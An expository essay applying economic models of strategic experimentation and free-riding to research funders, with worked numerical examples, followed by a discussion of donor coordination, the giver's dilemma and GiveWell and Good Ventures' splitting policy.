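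The new element is a feedback loop. With more players the frontier moves faster, so each player is willing to keep exploring at larger gaps. This leads to better technologies in the long run, and the prospect of these makes exploration worthwhile at still larger gaps. In Bolton and Harris's model, by contrast, Li points out that free-riding dominates as the group grows. At beliefs where exploring lowers a player's expected payoff today, each player's spending on it eventually shrinks to zero.

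The loop is strong enough to outweigh free-riding in large groups only under two conditions. The players must be patient, and the landscape must have what Li calls increasing returns to cooperation. If quality has an average trend of a per step and a variance of σ², this means that

2a/σ² is greater than −1.

The condition means that the average return grows with each step. Quality can still decline on average if it varies enough, because the return rises exponentially with quality and occasional large improvements can outweigh many small losses.

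Exponential growth is a strong assumption, and Li suspects that encouragement could not overcome free-riding if returns grew more slowly. Even when it does, the players still explore less than is efficient. The model may suit a field in which each result makes the next one possible, but it fits less naturally when a funder is deciding whether one approach works at all.

### Making exploration conditional

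In the models so far, each funder responds only to the current belief (or, in Li's model, the current gap). Hörner and colleagues let funders also respond to others' past actions. In their best equilibria, all funders explore fully until the belief falls to some cut-off, and if one funder holds back before then, the others stop exploring.

Suppose evidence arrives as a noisy stream and the belief has fallen to 4%. A funder that spends its budget on the risky agenda forgoes 0.88 a year, which is more than its own exploration is worth to it. But if holding back would cause the other three to stop as well, the funder must compare what it forgoes by spending one budget with the information from four budgets. The group would make the same comparison, so the funder continues until the group would want to stop. In the example, this happens when the belief reaches 3.3%, the efficient cut-off.

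The threat is credible because the belief changes in small steps. Shortly after a funder holds back, the belief will still be near 4%, well below the 9.1% at which any funder would explore alone. A funder that expects the others to stop is therefore better off stopping too.

The threat fails when breakthroughs are conclusive. Suppose four funders have agreed to continue until their belief is a little below 9.1%, and one of them skips the last round before the agreed stopping point. If the others have a breakthrough, they will all fund the agenda forever, whether or not that funder skipped. If they don't, the belief falls to the stopping point, where they had planned to stop anyway. The others can't make that funder worse off in either case, so it skips. Because the funders can foresee this, none of them will agree to go below 9.1%.

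Conditional funding can still speed up exploration. In the best equilibrium of the original running example, exploration stops after 7.3 funder-years, as before, but all four funders explore fully until then, so they reach that point in about 1.8 years. Each can expect an average return of 1.41 a year, compared with 1.32 when they behave alike in the Markov equilibrium and 1.46 when they decide jointly. About two thirds of the loss from free-riding therefore comes from slow exploration, which conditional funding could prevent.

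Suggestive successes fall in between. After a success, the other funders can still withhold exploration that a defector would value, but the higher belief makes the defector more willing to explore alone. The group can reach the efficient cut-off only if a success at that cut-off would leave the belief below the lone funder's cut-off. This requires a bad agenda to produce successes at more than 1/N of the good agenda's rate. The example, with four funders and a rate of exactly one quarter, narrowly fails this condition. A success would raise the belief from 1.5% to 5.9%, and a lone funder would explore at any belief above 4%. Even so, the best equilibrium is close to efficient.

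| Kind of evidence | One funder alone | Four behaving alike (Markov) | Four in the best equilibrium | Four jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive breakthroughs | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| Suggestive successes | 4.0% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Noisy stream | 9.1% | 8.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

*Belief at which exploration stops in the running example. The cut-offs for suggestive successes are lower partly because a bad agenda returns 0.75 a year in that version.*

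Hörner and colleagues' own example with suggestive successes has the same pattern. A lone player stops at 45.5%, five players who behave alike stop at 45.0%, players in the best equilibrium stop at 39.9%, and an efficient group stops at 27.0%. In both examples, conditional behaviour lowers the stopping point far more than encouragement does.

### Would a funder carry out the threat?

Hörner and colleagues construct a severe punishment in which players avoid the risky option even when they believe it has the higher expected return, and a random draw decides when they may try it again. A foundation that thought an agenda had a 50% chance of being good would have to stop funding it because another foundation had skipped a grant. A board seems unlikely to agree to this, especially if it cares about the research.

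But a milder threat seems to achieve nearly as much. If one funder holds back, the others could return to deciding separately, each exploring only as much as it wants to at the current belief. If the funders can react quickly, a free-rider would lose enough from this to be deterred. With a noisy stream, exploration would still reach the efficient cut-off. With suggestive successes, putting the milder punishment into Hörner and colleagues' condition gives a cut-off of about 2.0% instead of 1.8%. No funder would have to give up an agenda it would have funded alone. A foundation that renews a grant only if its co-funders renew theirs makes much the same threat.

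Even the milder threat has a weakness, because once one funder has held back, all of them, including those doing the punishing, would gain by forgiving it and exploring fully again. If they are likely to talk and forgive, a free-rider has less to fear. But the others may no longer trust the funder that held back, and cooperation could then collapse even if no one means to punish it.

A more serious difficulty is that Hörner and colleagues' results hold only if players can revise their decisions often enough. A foundation that reviews its grants once a year receives a year's evidence at once, so the shared belief may have changed a lot before it can respond to another funder's withdrawal. Players in the model also always hold the same belief, so they can recognise free-riding. Real funders may not be able to tell whether another funder has stopped in order to free-ride or because it has lost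 confidence in the agenda. Hörner and colleagues also acknowledge that subjects in a laboratory experiment with conclusive breakthroughs did not play the best equilibrium.

### What kind of evidence does research produce?

In their paper on Poisson bandits, Keller and Rady give examples of evidence that arrives in lumps, including a completed paper within a longer research agenda and one of a sequence of crucial proofs. Such results usually raise confidence in an agenda without settling whether it is good. Even a correct proof, for example, may rest on assumptions that no real system meets. Some agendas produce measurements steadily, such as scores on a standard test, but funders often see these only when a grantee reports.

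The case where successes are suggestive therefore seems the best guide to most research. If so, the earlier result that separate funders can't explore longer than a lone funder is too pessimistic, since it depends on a single success settling the question. But encouragement alone adds little exploration. In the example, the group acting jointly would explore for 6.5 funder-years longer than a lone funder if no success came. Encouragement supplies about half a funder-year of this, and the best conditional arrangement supplies about 5.6. Most of the possible improvement therefore depends on whether funders notice when another withdraws, and whether they would change their own grants in response.

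## What changes when results are private, effort is hidden or funders are unequal?

The calculations so far assume that funders see each other's results as well as each other's grants, that they share only information, and that they all have the same budget. Real funders often meet none of these assumptions. They keep some results to themselves, they may benefit from a successful safety method they didn't fund, and one of them may have more money than all the others combined.

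### When funders see the grants but not the results

In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) return to their model of two players who take turns, but now each sees what the other funds but not the results, just as an oil company can see a rival's rig without knowing what the drill has found. A funder that has a breakthrough keeps funding the agenda forever, so when funder A renews its grant, funder B can't tell whether A has succeeded or is still trying. B is therefore more optimistic than it would be if it had seen A's tests fail.

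Suppose that A and B decide in rounds, with A going first. The safe agenda returns 1 a round and the risky one, if good, an average of 3, as in the running example. Each test of a good agenda succeeds half the time, a return that comes one round later is worth 70% as much, and both funders start with a belief of 25%. (These numbers are illustrative, and the results follow from the paper's formulas.)

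If results are public and A's test fails, both funders' belief falls to 14%. This is below the 19% at which a lone funder would stop, so neither runs a second test. If results are private, B's belief is still 25% after A's test. B knows that it will soon learn the result, because A will renew its grant only if the test succeeded. B's own test is therefore less valuable, since it will matter only if A's has failed. This raises the belief that B needs from 19% to 24%, but B's 25% is still just above that, so it tests too. If both tests fail, both funders stop.

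Two tests is also the efficient number here, so secrecy removes the shortfall in testing and cuts the chance of missing a good agenda from 50% to 25%.

After a failure, A could also bluff. If it renewed its grant anyway, B would conclude that A had succeeded and would pay for another test, whose result A would eventually learn. Renault and colleagues define an encouragement cut-off, the belief above which it is worth paying for one test in order to get the results of two. In the example it is 16%, so at 14% A doesn't bluff. At higher beliefs the funders keep exploring, because any plan to stop would give one of them a reason to make one more grant so that the other resumes testing. The encouragement cut-off is always close to the efficient one, since two more failures would take a funder's belief from the first to below the second.

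In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the players make at least as many unsuccessful tests as they would if results were public, and they eventually stop if the agenda is bad. Renault and colleagues also prove that, in equilibria where nobody chooses at random and each player treats the other's stopping as proof of failure, the number of unsuccessful tests is at most two below the efficient number and at most twice that number. It can be twice the efficient number because neither player learns anything from the other while both would continue whatever they had found, so each may make the full efficient number of tests itself. In the December 2025 version of the paper, they described exploration in these equilibria as at least socially optimal. In the accepted version, they describe it as never significantly below the optimum, which allows for a shortfall of up to two tests.

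Equilibria of this kind may not exist when players are very patient, unless a good agenda succeeds at almost every attempt. A foundation with decades of grants ahead of it is patient, and research rarely succeeds that reliably. For such funders, the only firm conclusion is that keeping results private doesn't reduce exploration.

### Is this a reason not to publish negative results?

More exploration doesn't necessarily bring higher returns, as the two-funder example shows. So even if hiding failures keeps other funders hopeful and exploring, it doesn't follow that funders should hide them.

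| | Tests made if all fail | Chance of missing a good agenda | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public results | 1 | 50% | 1.17 |
| Private results | 2 | 25% | 1.16 |
| Two tests agreed in advance, with public results | 2 | 25% | 1.25 |

*Gains are for both funders together, over and above what the safe agenda would return, measured in rounds of its return. The first row assumes that A tests at once.*

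Secrecy doubles exploration but barely changes the total gain. The second test costs the same whether or not anyone publishes the result, but when results are private, A learns of B's success only by seeing B renew its grant, so A joins one round later than it could have. It would be best to run both tests and publish both results, but the funders can't achieve this separately, because B would refuse to run the second test after seeing the first fail. In other cases, secrecy leads to too many tests, and if the agenda is bad, all the extra ones are wasted.

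The comparison is also between publishing everything and publishing nothing, whereas people who worry about unpublished negative results usually have in mind a field that publishes its successes but not its failures. If B knows that A would have announced a success, B can infer from silence after A's grant ends that the test failed. Hiding failures would therefore encourage nobody, as long as the grants are public and others know when to expect a result.

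The model also leaves out the most obvious benefit of publishing failures, which is that a detailed report lets other teams try something different. In the model, each test is a fresh draw with the same chance of success, so B's test is as useful as A's even if B doesn't know what A did. In practice, a research team that unknowingly repeats a failed experiment may learn almost nothing.

Delaying publication may be better than preventing it. The earlier work by Heidhues, Rady and Strack also shows that players with private results can explore efficiently if they can talk to each other freely and start out optimistic enough. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016) explains how. If the players agree not to reveal breakthroughs for a while, each player's belief in the risky option falls slowly, because the player learns only from its own failures. When they have done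 the efficient amount of exploration, even an unsuccessful player still thinks the risky option is worth choosing for its immediate return alone, so nobody has had a reason to stop early. Funders could try something similar by agreeing to publish all their results on one date.

### When a success pays everyone

In the models so far, a funder benefits from another's success only by learning from it. Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, study a team whose members work on one project with an uncertain outcome. All of them benefit from a success, and none can see how hard the others work. Each member can therefore leave the work to others and still share both the information and the reward. They find that the team does too little work and postpones what it does. Effort declines over time but never stops, and larger teams take longer to succeed.

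Suppose that four funders support a joint project. Spending a full budget on it costs 1 a year and, if the project is good, produces a success at the usual rate of 0.2 a year. The success is worth 50 to each funder and ends the project. A funder on its own would continue until it believed the project had only a 10% chance of being good, because at that point the expected benefit of a year's spending (10% of 0.2 times 50) equals its cost of 1. If the four decided jointly, they would count all four rewards and continue until the chance fell to 2.5%.

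Now consider a funder that could spend a little money today or slightly later. If it waits, any success that the money would have produced comes later, which is a loss. But it also pays later, and if another funder succeeds in the meantime it never has to pay at all. In an equilibrium where the funders behave alike and spend only part of their budgets, these effects must balance. This happens when the other funders' combined spending, in full budgets, is

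μ(1/α − 1/p),

where α is the lone funder's cut-off of 10% and μ is 0.25 as before. At a belief of 15%, the other three funders together spend 0.83 of a budget, so all four spend 1.11. With two funders the total would be 1.67, and with ten it would be 0.93, which is less than one funder would spend alone. As the belief approaches 10%, spending shrinks towards zero.

The formula also shows that patient funders procrastinate more. Halving their discount rate would halve their spending at any belief where they hold back, because they would lose less by waiting.

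### Would it help to see who is doing the work?

Bonatti and Hörner find that revealing hidden effort doesn't necessarily help. Funders could reveal theirs by, for instance, reporting their spending each quarter. Dong notes that when players all behave alike and respond only to current beliefs, they procrastinate more if they can observe each other's effort.

If one funder spends more this quarter without success and the others can see the extra spending, they take the lack of success as stronger evidence against the project and cut their own spending next quarter. A funder that holds back keeps the others more hopeful, so they spend more later. If spending is hidden, holding back has no such effect, because the others assume the funder spent as usual. The table shows how large the difference is in the example.

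| Belief | One funder alone | Four, spending hidden | Four, spending visible | Four jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2.22 | 0.35 | 4 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.67 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 15% | 1 | 1.11 | 0.04 | 4 |

*Total spending on the joint project, in full budgets, while no success has come. The figures are calculated from the model's assumptions and don't come from the paper.*

This probably understates the benefits of visible spending, because it leaves out the conditional grants discussed earlier, which work only if funders can see each other's spending.

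People in a laboratory didn't behave as the theory predicts either. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) had pairs choose their effort in two stages. Some pairs worked on a joint project and others on separate ones, and only some could see each other's effort. In joint projects, participants worked harder when effort was visible, although the theory predicts they would work less. They became more pessimistic when a partner's effort failed and expected their partners to react the same way, but they didn't hold back early on. Brütt thinks the best explanation is that they were leading by example and setting a norm of high effort. The experiment had only two people per team and two stages, so it can't show whether such a norm would survive years of disappointing results.

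### What a deadline does

A deadline discourages procrastination because funders cannot postpone spending past it. Suppose that the four funders with hidden spending start out believing there is a 30% chance that the project is good, and agree to end it after 18 months. Spending their full budgets from the first day is then an equilibrium. If the project is good, they have a 70% chance of success by the deadline. Without a deadline, they would have a 44% chance after 18 months and would need nearly five years to reach 70%.

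The deadline also ends some projects that are still worth pursuing. After 18 months without a success, the funders still see an 11% chance that the project is good, far above the joint cut-off of 2.5%. They miss 30% of good projects, compared with 26% if they continued indefinitely at their own slow pace. In this example, finishing three years sooner seems worth that small increase.

Making the deadline believable is harder. At 11%, each funder would still be willing to spend a little more by itself, so they would all want an extension when the deadline arrived. If they expect to get one, they have the same reason to wait as before. A foundation that plans to spend all its money and close by a fixed date may therefore set a more convincing deadline than a committee that can vote to renew its own programme.

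Deadlines can also distort what people report. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) models partners who can hide their successes as well as their effort. When the deadline is far away, unsuccessful partners free-ride. As it approaches, successful partners stop revealing their successes so that the others will keep working.

### When one funder knows more

Seeing what another funder does is more useful when that funder has better information. Dong adds a private signal about the risky project to the two-player version of Keller and colleagues' model. One player receives the signal at the start, which leaves it either more or less optimistic than the other. After that, each player sees everything the other does and finds.

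Suppose two foundations fund the same agenda, only one of them has expert staff, and no breakthrough comes. If the expert foundation keeps up its full spending, the other may infer that the experts had good news at the start. That can offset the discouraging lack of results, so the less informed foundation may increase its spending over time. This never happens in the equilibrium where equally informed funders behave alike.

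An expert foundation that received a bad signal may still imitate an optimist for a while to draw in the other foundation's money. It would not have explored alone at such a low belief, but the other's growing contribution makes exploring worthwhile. In Dong's equilibrium, a pessimistic expert imitates an optimist only some of the time, and the longer the expert keeps exploring, the more confident the other foundation becomes that it is an optimist. Exploration can continue in this way down to the belief at which the two would stop if they cooperated.

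Dong finds that if the signal is precise enough, a planner who wants the highest total return should give it to only one of the two players. A pessimistic expert and the uninformed player both gain. An optimistic expert gets less help because the uninformed player is slow to believe it, but with a precise signal it has little left to learn. The equilibrium also requires pessimistic signals to be fairly common, since otherwise the uninformed player would have little doubt for the expert to remove. And the uninformed player must have no other way to find out the signal, so funders who share advisers or ask each other would lose this benefit.

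### When one funder learns faster

*Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2020) models two players who explore the same kind of risky option with different technologies. One example is a large multinational oil company that drills better than its neighbour. If the option is good, the player with the better technology discovers this sooner on average.

The stronger player is always the last to stop exploring. It has the lower cut-off, because each unit of its time is more likely to produce a breakthrough, and nobody explores below that cut-off. The total amount of exploration is the same in every Markov equilibrium, although the speed of exploration may differ.

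Equal players have to swap the roles of pioneer and free-rider at least once, but players who are unequal enough don't. The stronger player gains so little from waiting for a slow partner that it explores down to its own cut-off, while the weaker one stops earlier and free-rides. Das and colleagues show that whenever this arrangement is an equilibrium, it gives a higher total return than any other equilibrium. A 10% difference in speed is enough in one of their examples, where the weaker player stops at a belief of 49%, although it would be efficient to continue to 41%.

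The speed at which a player can test a risky option has to be weighed against the safe return it gives up. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) find that the player with the better safe option explores less, provided the players' safe returns differ enough for each to use a simple cut-off rule. They suggest this is one reason new technologies often come from start-ups. Similarly, a funder with an excellent established programme may be poorly placed to pioneer new agendas, even if it could test them quickly.

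### One funder with three of the four budgets

Suppose one funder in the running example holds three of the four budgets and a small funder holds the fourth. Suppose also that the large funder's returns grow in proportion to its budget, so it earns 3 a year from the safe agenda and 9 from a good risky one, and that it produces breakthroughs three times as often. The earlier formula for a lone funder then gives it a cut-off of 3.7%.

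| | Exploration stops at | Amount, in funder-years | Chance of abandoning a good agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal funders, separately | 9.1% | 7.3 | 23% |
| One funder with three budgets, one with one | 3.7% | 12.1 | 9% |
| All four budgets, jointly | 2.9% | 13.4 | 7% |

Total spending power is the same in each row. Giving one funder three quarters of it removes most of the loss, because that funder counts three quarters of the total benefit when deciding whether to continue. Some loss remains because the large funder ignores the benefit to the small one.

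Exploration is also much faster. The two funders are unequal enough for the simple arrangement to be an equilibrium. Both explore fully for about six weeks, until their belief falls to 28%. The large funder then continues alone for almost four years. Their average return is 1.45 a year per budget, close to the 1.46 they could get by deciding jointly and well above the 1.32 for four equal funders who behave alike. The small funder earns more per budget than the large one, 1.51 a year against 1.43, because it pays for hardly any of the exploration.

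The stopping point depends on the size of the largest funder, not on how many small funders share the rest of the money. If the largest had only two of the four budgets, exploration would stop at 5.3%, and a good agenda would go undiscovered 13% of the time.

The other assumptions of the running example still apply to these figures: results are public, breakthroughs are conclusive, funders share a starting belief of 30%, and each funder counts only its own returns. The figures also assume that the large funder decides as a single body. If three programme directors each controlled a third of its money and cared only about their own programme's results, they would behave like three small funders.

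In Das and colleagues' main model, the safe return is the same for both players, whereas here it grows with the budget. But dividing all the large funder's returns by three would not change its choices, and would leave two players with the same returns who learn at different speeds, a case Das and colleagues also cover. So the large funder's lower cut-off comes entirely from learning three times as fast for each unit of return it gives up.

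The most doubtful assumption is that a good agenda can use three budgets as productively as one. A new line of research may have only a handful of people able to work on it, and extra money doesn't immediately produce more. If the agenda could never use more than one budget, a breakthrough would be worth no more to the large funder than to a small one. The large funder would then give up at 9.1% too, and the chance of abandoning a good agenda would return to 23%, however concentrated the money was.

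## Do funders who want the same thing still free-ride?

In the calculations so far, each funder counts only its own returns. But a charitable foundation usually wants some change in the world, and it has no obvious reason to care whose grants bring it about. Such a funder already counts what its test is worth to others, so it may not have the free-riding problem that the models describe. This objection is correct if the funders' aims and beliefs are identical. Otherwise, how much of the problem remains depends on how closely they match.

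### How much does a funder have to care?

In the earlier example of two funders and one test, the test cost 1 and, at a belief of 30%, brought each funder an expected gain of 0.75. Suppose a funder gives the other's gain a weight of w, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means counting it as fully as its own. It makes the test if

0.75 + 0.75w is greater than 1,

which requires a weight above one third. So the funder needn't be impartial. It can care almost three times as much about its own programme as about the other funder's and still pay for the test.

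With N funders, one of them would pay for the test alone if its belief were above 40% divided by 1 + w(N − 1). The same adjustment applies in the running example with four funders, where a funder exploring alone decides as if the returns of 1 + 3w funders were at stake.

| Weight on each other funder's gain | One test, two funders | One test, ten funders | Running example, four funders |
|---|---|---|---|
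| 0 | 40% | 40% | 9.1% |
| 1/3 | 30% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 1/2 | 27% | 7% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 2.9% |

*Belief below which a funder won't explore if nobody else does.*

Even a little concern for others has a large effect in a large group, because each funder takes more people's gains into account. If ten funders each give the others' gains one third the weight of their own, their cut-off moves most of the way from the selfish level to the efficient one.

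### Why the best joint plan is stable

If every funder values the others' gains as much as its own, and they all share the same beliefs, they are all trying to maximise the same total. The joint plan that maximises this total is an equilibrium, meaning that no funder can do better by departing from it while the others keep to it. Any departure that did better would raise the total, which is already as high as it can be.

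*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) applies this reasoning to elections in which voters want the same outcome but have different information. The reasoning therefore covers funders who can't see all of each other's results, as long as they would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Such funders also have no reason to bluff about a failed test, whereas a funder in the model with private results sometimes did.

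Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, made a related point about moral theories. If a theory gives everyone the same aims, people who all follow it successfully will achieve those aims at least as well as they would have by any other strategy. But if a theory tells parents to put their own children first, parents who all follow it can leave all their children worse off. A foundation whose trustees mainly want their own programme to succeed is in the parents' position, even though the programme is charitable.

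None of this guarantees that funders with the same aims will find the best plan. Other, worse patterns of behaviour can be stable too.

### When funders can't talk to each other

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* gives a simple example. Two donors like the same two charities, each of which can make good use of $10,000. Each donor has $10,000 and picks a charity at random. Half the time they pick the same one, and the other charity gets nothing. Neither donor is free-riding, and they could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand who will fund which charity.

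The same thing can happen with the single test. At a belief of 50%, two self-interested funders who couldn't tell what the other would do left the agenda untested 64% of the time. If each valued the other's gains as much as its own, each would test with a probability of 60%, and the chance of no test would fall to 16%. At a belief of 30%, where self-interested funders never test, the chance of no test would fall to 44%. So sharing an aim makes a test more likely even when funders can't communicate, but it leaves a substantial risk that neither funder tests.

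### Two grants and three agendas

Many funders agree about the best use of money but not about the second best. Suppose two funders have one grant each, and both value a shared risky agenda at 10. A second grant to that agenda would add nothing. Each funder also has a favourite agenda of its own, which it values at 8. The table shows the outcomes when each values the other's favourite at 3 and when each values it at 8.

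| What the funders do | Other's favourite worth 3 | Other's favourite worth 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One funds the shared agenda, the other its own favourite | 13 for the first, 18 for the second | 18 each |
| Each funds its own favourite | 11 each | 16 each |
| Both fund the shared agenda | 10 each | 10 each |

Each funder wants the other to pay for the shared agenda if it values the other's favourite at only 3, but doesn't mind which of them pays if it values that favourite at 8.

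Suppose the two funders behave alike and can't communicate. A funder that chooses the shared agenda gives up 8, and it adds 10 only if the other funder hasn't chosen that agenda too. It is indifferent when there is an 80% chance that the other hasn't. In equilibrium, each therefore funds the shared agenda with a probability of 20%, and the agenda goes unfunded 64% of the time. This is true in both cases, because a funder's choice doesn't affect whether the other funds its own favourite, so how much the first funder values that favourite makes no difference.

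If the shared agenda were worth 20 instead of 10, it would go unfunded only 16% of the time. With ten funders and the original values, it would go unfunded 78% of the time.

The shared agenda goes unfunded 64% of the time in both cases, but the funders free-ride only when the other's favourite is worth 3. When it is worth 8, one in five is the best probability of funding the shared agenda that they could both use, and they lack only communication. When it is worth 3, both would be better off if each funded the shared agenda 45% of the time. It would then go unfunded only 30% of the time, and each funder's expected payoff would rise from 12.4 to 13.0. But neither would keep to this, because each would do better by leaving the shared agenda to the other. An outsider who saw only that nobody had funded the agenda couldn't tell whether the funders were free-riding.

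### What a message can do

When the other funder's favourite is worth 8, one message is enough for both funders to get 18. One funder says it will pay for the shared agenda, and the other has no reason to doubt this.

When it is worth 3, a funder that volunteers gets 13, slightly more than the 12.4 it could expect without an agreement. It would get 18 if the other volunteered instead, so each funder has a reason to say that it is committed to its own favourite. A funder that believes the other's claim does best by funding the shared agenda itself. But both would make this claim whether or not it was true, so neither can rely on the other's.

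A funder could make the claim true by immediately giving to its own favourite. Effective Altruism Concepts points out that the shared favourite gets nothing if both donors do this, each assuming the other will fund it. Having different second choices can therefore make funders rush to give as well as wait.

They could instead agree to share the cost. Cotton-Barratt and Leather worked out what a fair division might be in *Summary of findings*, research they describe as preliminary. They measure each funder's preference for the shared option, t, on a scale where a dollar to the other funder's second choice counts as 0 and a dollar to the funder's own second choice counts as 1. In the example, t is (10 − 3)/(8 − 3), or 1.4, for both funders.

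If funder A pays a share x of the cost, it gains t_A − x compared with each funding its own favourite, and funder B gains t_B − (1 − x). The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement, makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. This gives A a share of

x = (1 + t_A − t_B)/2.

If the formula gives a share below 0 or above 1, one donor pays for everything. With equal preferences each pays half, and in the example each gets 15.5. But a fair rule for dividing the cost doesn't by itself make funders honest, because A can gain by understating its interest. If A claimed to value the shared agenda at 9, its t would be 1.2 and its share would fall to 40%.

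### Wanting credit

A foundation may also want to be the one that made the grant. The economist S. Nageeb Ali told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that many people feel a "warm glow" from contributing personally (*A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali*, 2016). He added that they may also give because they want others to see them as altruistic.

The effect on exploration depends on what earns the credit. When each funder values the other's favourite at 8, their aims don't conflict, and the chance that the shared agenda goes unfunded is 64%. That chance rises to 81% if each funder gets an extra 1 for backing an agenda of its own, and falls to 49% if each gets an extra 1 for backing the shared agenda. A funder that wants to be known as a pioneer may therefore explore more than a selfless one, although both funders are then more likely to pay for the same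 thing.

### Disagreement is not free-riding

Two funders can want exactly the same thing and still hold different beliefs. In the one-test example, suppose each funder gives the other's gains full weight, and so would pay for a test if it thought the agenda had more than a 20% chance of being good. Funder A thinks the chance is 30% and funder B thinks it is 10%, so A will pay and B won't. B isn't free-riding, because it expects the test to bring the two of them a combined 0.5 at a cost of 1, and would rather A spent the money on something else.

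One way to tell a free-rider from a sceptic is therefore to ask whether a funder that refuses to pay would be pleased if somebody else did. A free-rider would be pleased because it would get the result for nothing, while a sceptic who cares how others spend their money would not. If B's scepticism is justified, an agreement to share the cost would only split the wasted money between the funders.

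Disagreement can still lead to free-riding indirectly. Even if two funders have the same ultimate aims, one might value the other's favourite agenda at 3 instead of 8 because it thinks the other has misjudged the evidence. It then has a reason to let the other pay for the agenda they agree on, because that leaves the other less money for the one it considers poor. So funders who share a goal but don't trust each other's judgement may free-ride on the agendas they both think are best.

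### The giver's dilemma

Karnofsky described a real case of this problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). Suppose Alice and Bob would each be willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap, meaning the additional money it can use well. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they have a reason to give the charity nothing and support something else. Each therefore benefits from hiding their plans and waiting. Karnofsky preferred that they be honest and pay half each.

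GiveWell had just faced a version of this. A donor privately told it that they would give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor, whose values differed slightly, wanted it to raise as much as $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would have ended up with about $6.3 million, compared with about $7.3 million if the donor had kept quiet until GiveWell's other donors had given. Telling GiveWell about the gift could therefore have cancelled its entire effect. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those totals, so that donors would still have some reason to share their plans.

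In a comment on the post, Michelle Hutchinson argued that paying half each is ideal only if Alice and Bob each trust their own judgement more than the other's. Otherwise, they wouldn't mind which of them supported the first charity, and they could choose the next best one together. This is the case in the two-grant example where each funder values the other's favourite at 8. Hutchinson acknowledged that her argument assumes they have similar values.

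There is a little evidence that donors do wait. *Solving donation coordination problems* is an online discussion that followed a fundraising appeal by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. In a poll of 29 people who hadn't donated, 14 said they had held off at least partly to see whether the appeal would reach its goal without them, though only one gave this as the main reason. In a second poll, with 13 respondents and more options, 12 said they mainly doubted whether more money for the organisation would do the most good, and nobody said they were mainly worried about replacing other donations. Both polls were small and voluntary, but they suggest that donors can wait for others and also disagree about where money would do the most good, and that the disagreement may matter more.

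### Funging, matching and splitting

The dilemma is harder when one donor is much larger than the rest. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, took GiveWell's advice on how much to give to the charities GiveWell also recommended to the public. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three policies.

The first was to wait until individuals had given and then fill whatever gap was left. Under this policy, a $100 gift from an individual would reduce Good Ventures' grant by $100. The charity would gain nothing, and the individual would in effect fund whatever Good Ventures did with the money it saved. This effect, called "funging" (from "fungible"), gives individuals no reason to support the recommended charities. Ali thought they would eventually realise that their gifts made no difference, though it might take a couple of years.

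Under the second policy, matching, Good Ventures would add a dollar for each dollar that individuals gave. This would encourage individuals to give, but their choices would determine how much Good Ventures gave and to which charities.

GiveWell chose the third, which it called splitting. Good Ventures would commit in advance to giving exactly its fair share of the gap, whatever other donors did. A dollar from an individual would then add a dollar to the charity's income that year. GiveWell made an exception for the $24.9 million of needs it considered most valuable, because it cared more about filling these than about other donors' incentives. It recommended that Good Ventures give the larger of the full $24.9 million and half the cost of a wider set of good opportunities. The half share was larger, at about $44.4 million.

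GiveWell had already studied these charities about as thoroughly as it could, so the policy is better evidence of how donors wait for each other than of how they explore. But the problem is the same as with a shared agenda, because each donor may prefer that somebody else pay.

### Was splitting fair?

In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman argued that the policy treated other donors as opponents before they had done anything uncooperative. He also thought that Good Ventures' fair share was probably more than 80%, given how much richer it was than the other donors. And he argued that partial funding could mislead the public by suggesting both that Good Ventures saw these charities as among the best uses of its own money and that there wasn't enough money to fund them fully.

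GiveWell's original post partly answers the first two points. GiveWell presented splitting as a substitute for negotiating with thousands of people it couldn't talk to individually, and said that with another large donor it would try to agree on a split. It admitted that 50% was hard to justify, but it didn't want to base the figure on what individuals were likely to give, since that would bring back the incentives it was trying to avoid. This is a better argument for fixing the share in advance than for setting it at 50%. On the third point, GiveWell had explained its reasoning publicly, but donors who never read the explanation could still have got the wrong impression.

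The disagreement about cooperation depends largely on what other donors would do with their money if Good Ventures filled the gaps. In the first part of a series on GiveWell, Hoffman argued that a funder that doesn't consider itself extremely special shouldn't worry much about crowding out others' giving, because nothing would be lost if individuals moved their money to something equally good. GiveWell feared losing tens of millions of dollars a year in support for these charities, and Ali thought that donors might turn to less effective ones. In the two-grant example, Hoffman's view is closer to valuing the other funder's favourite at 8, and GiveWell's is closer to valuing it at 3.

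A reader objected to Hoffman that if two donors share a first choice but not a second, full cooperation wouldn't leave either of them to fund the first choice alone. Hoffman agreed, but replied that donors could keep each other informed and that Good Ventures could correct for any excess by giving less the next year. That correction is itself a form of funging, so it would work only if individuals cared about the total good done and not about the effect of their own gifts. In the third part of the series, Hoffman argued that the case for splitting depends on very pessimistic assumptions about whether effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources, can cooperate. He added that nobody seemed to have seriously tested these assumptions.

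### What happens when the gap comes back

Reflective Disequilibrium (2016), a blog whose author disclosed consulting work for GiveWell, pointed out that even if the case for splitting is sound, splitting can become a slow form of funging. Suppose a charity's unfilled gap carries over to the next year, and the large donor again pays for half of whatever is missing. An individual's $100 gift makes next year's gap $100 smaller, so the large donor gives $50 less that year, $25 less the year after, and $12.50 less the year after that. After three years, the gift has added only $12.50 to the charity's total funding.

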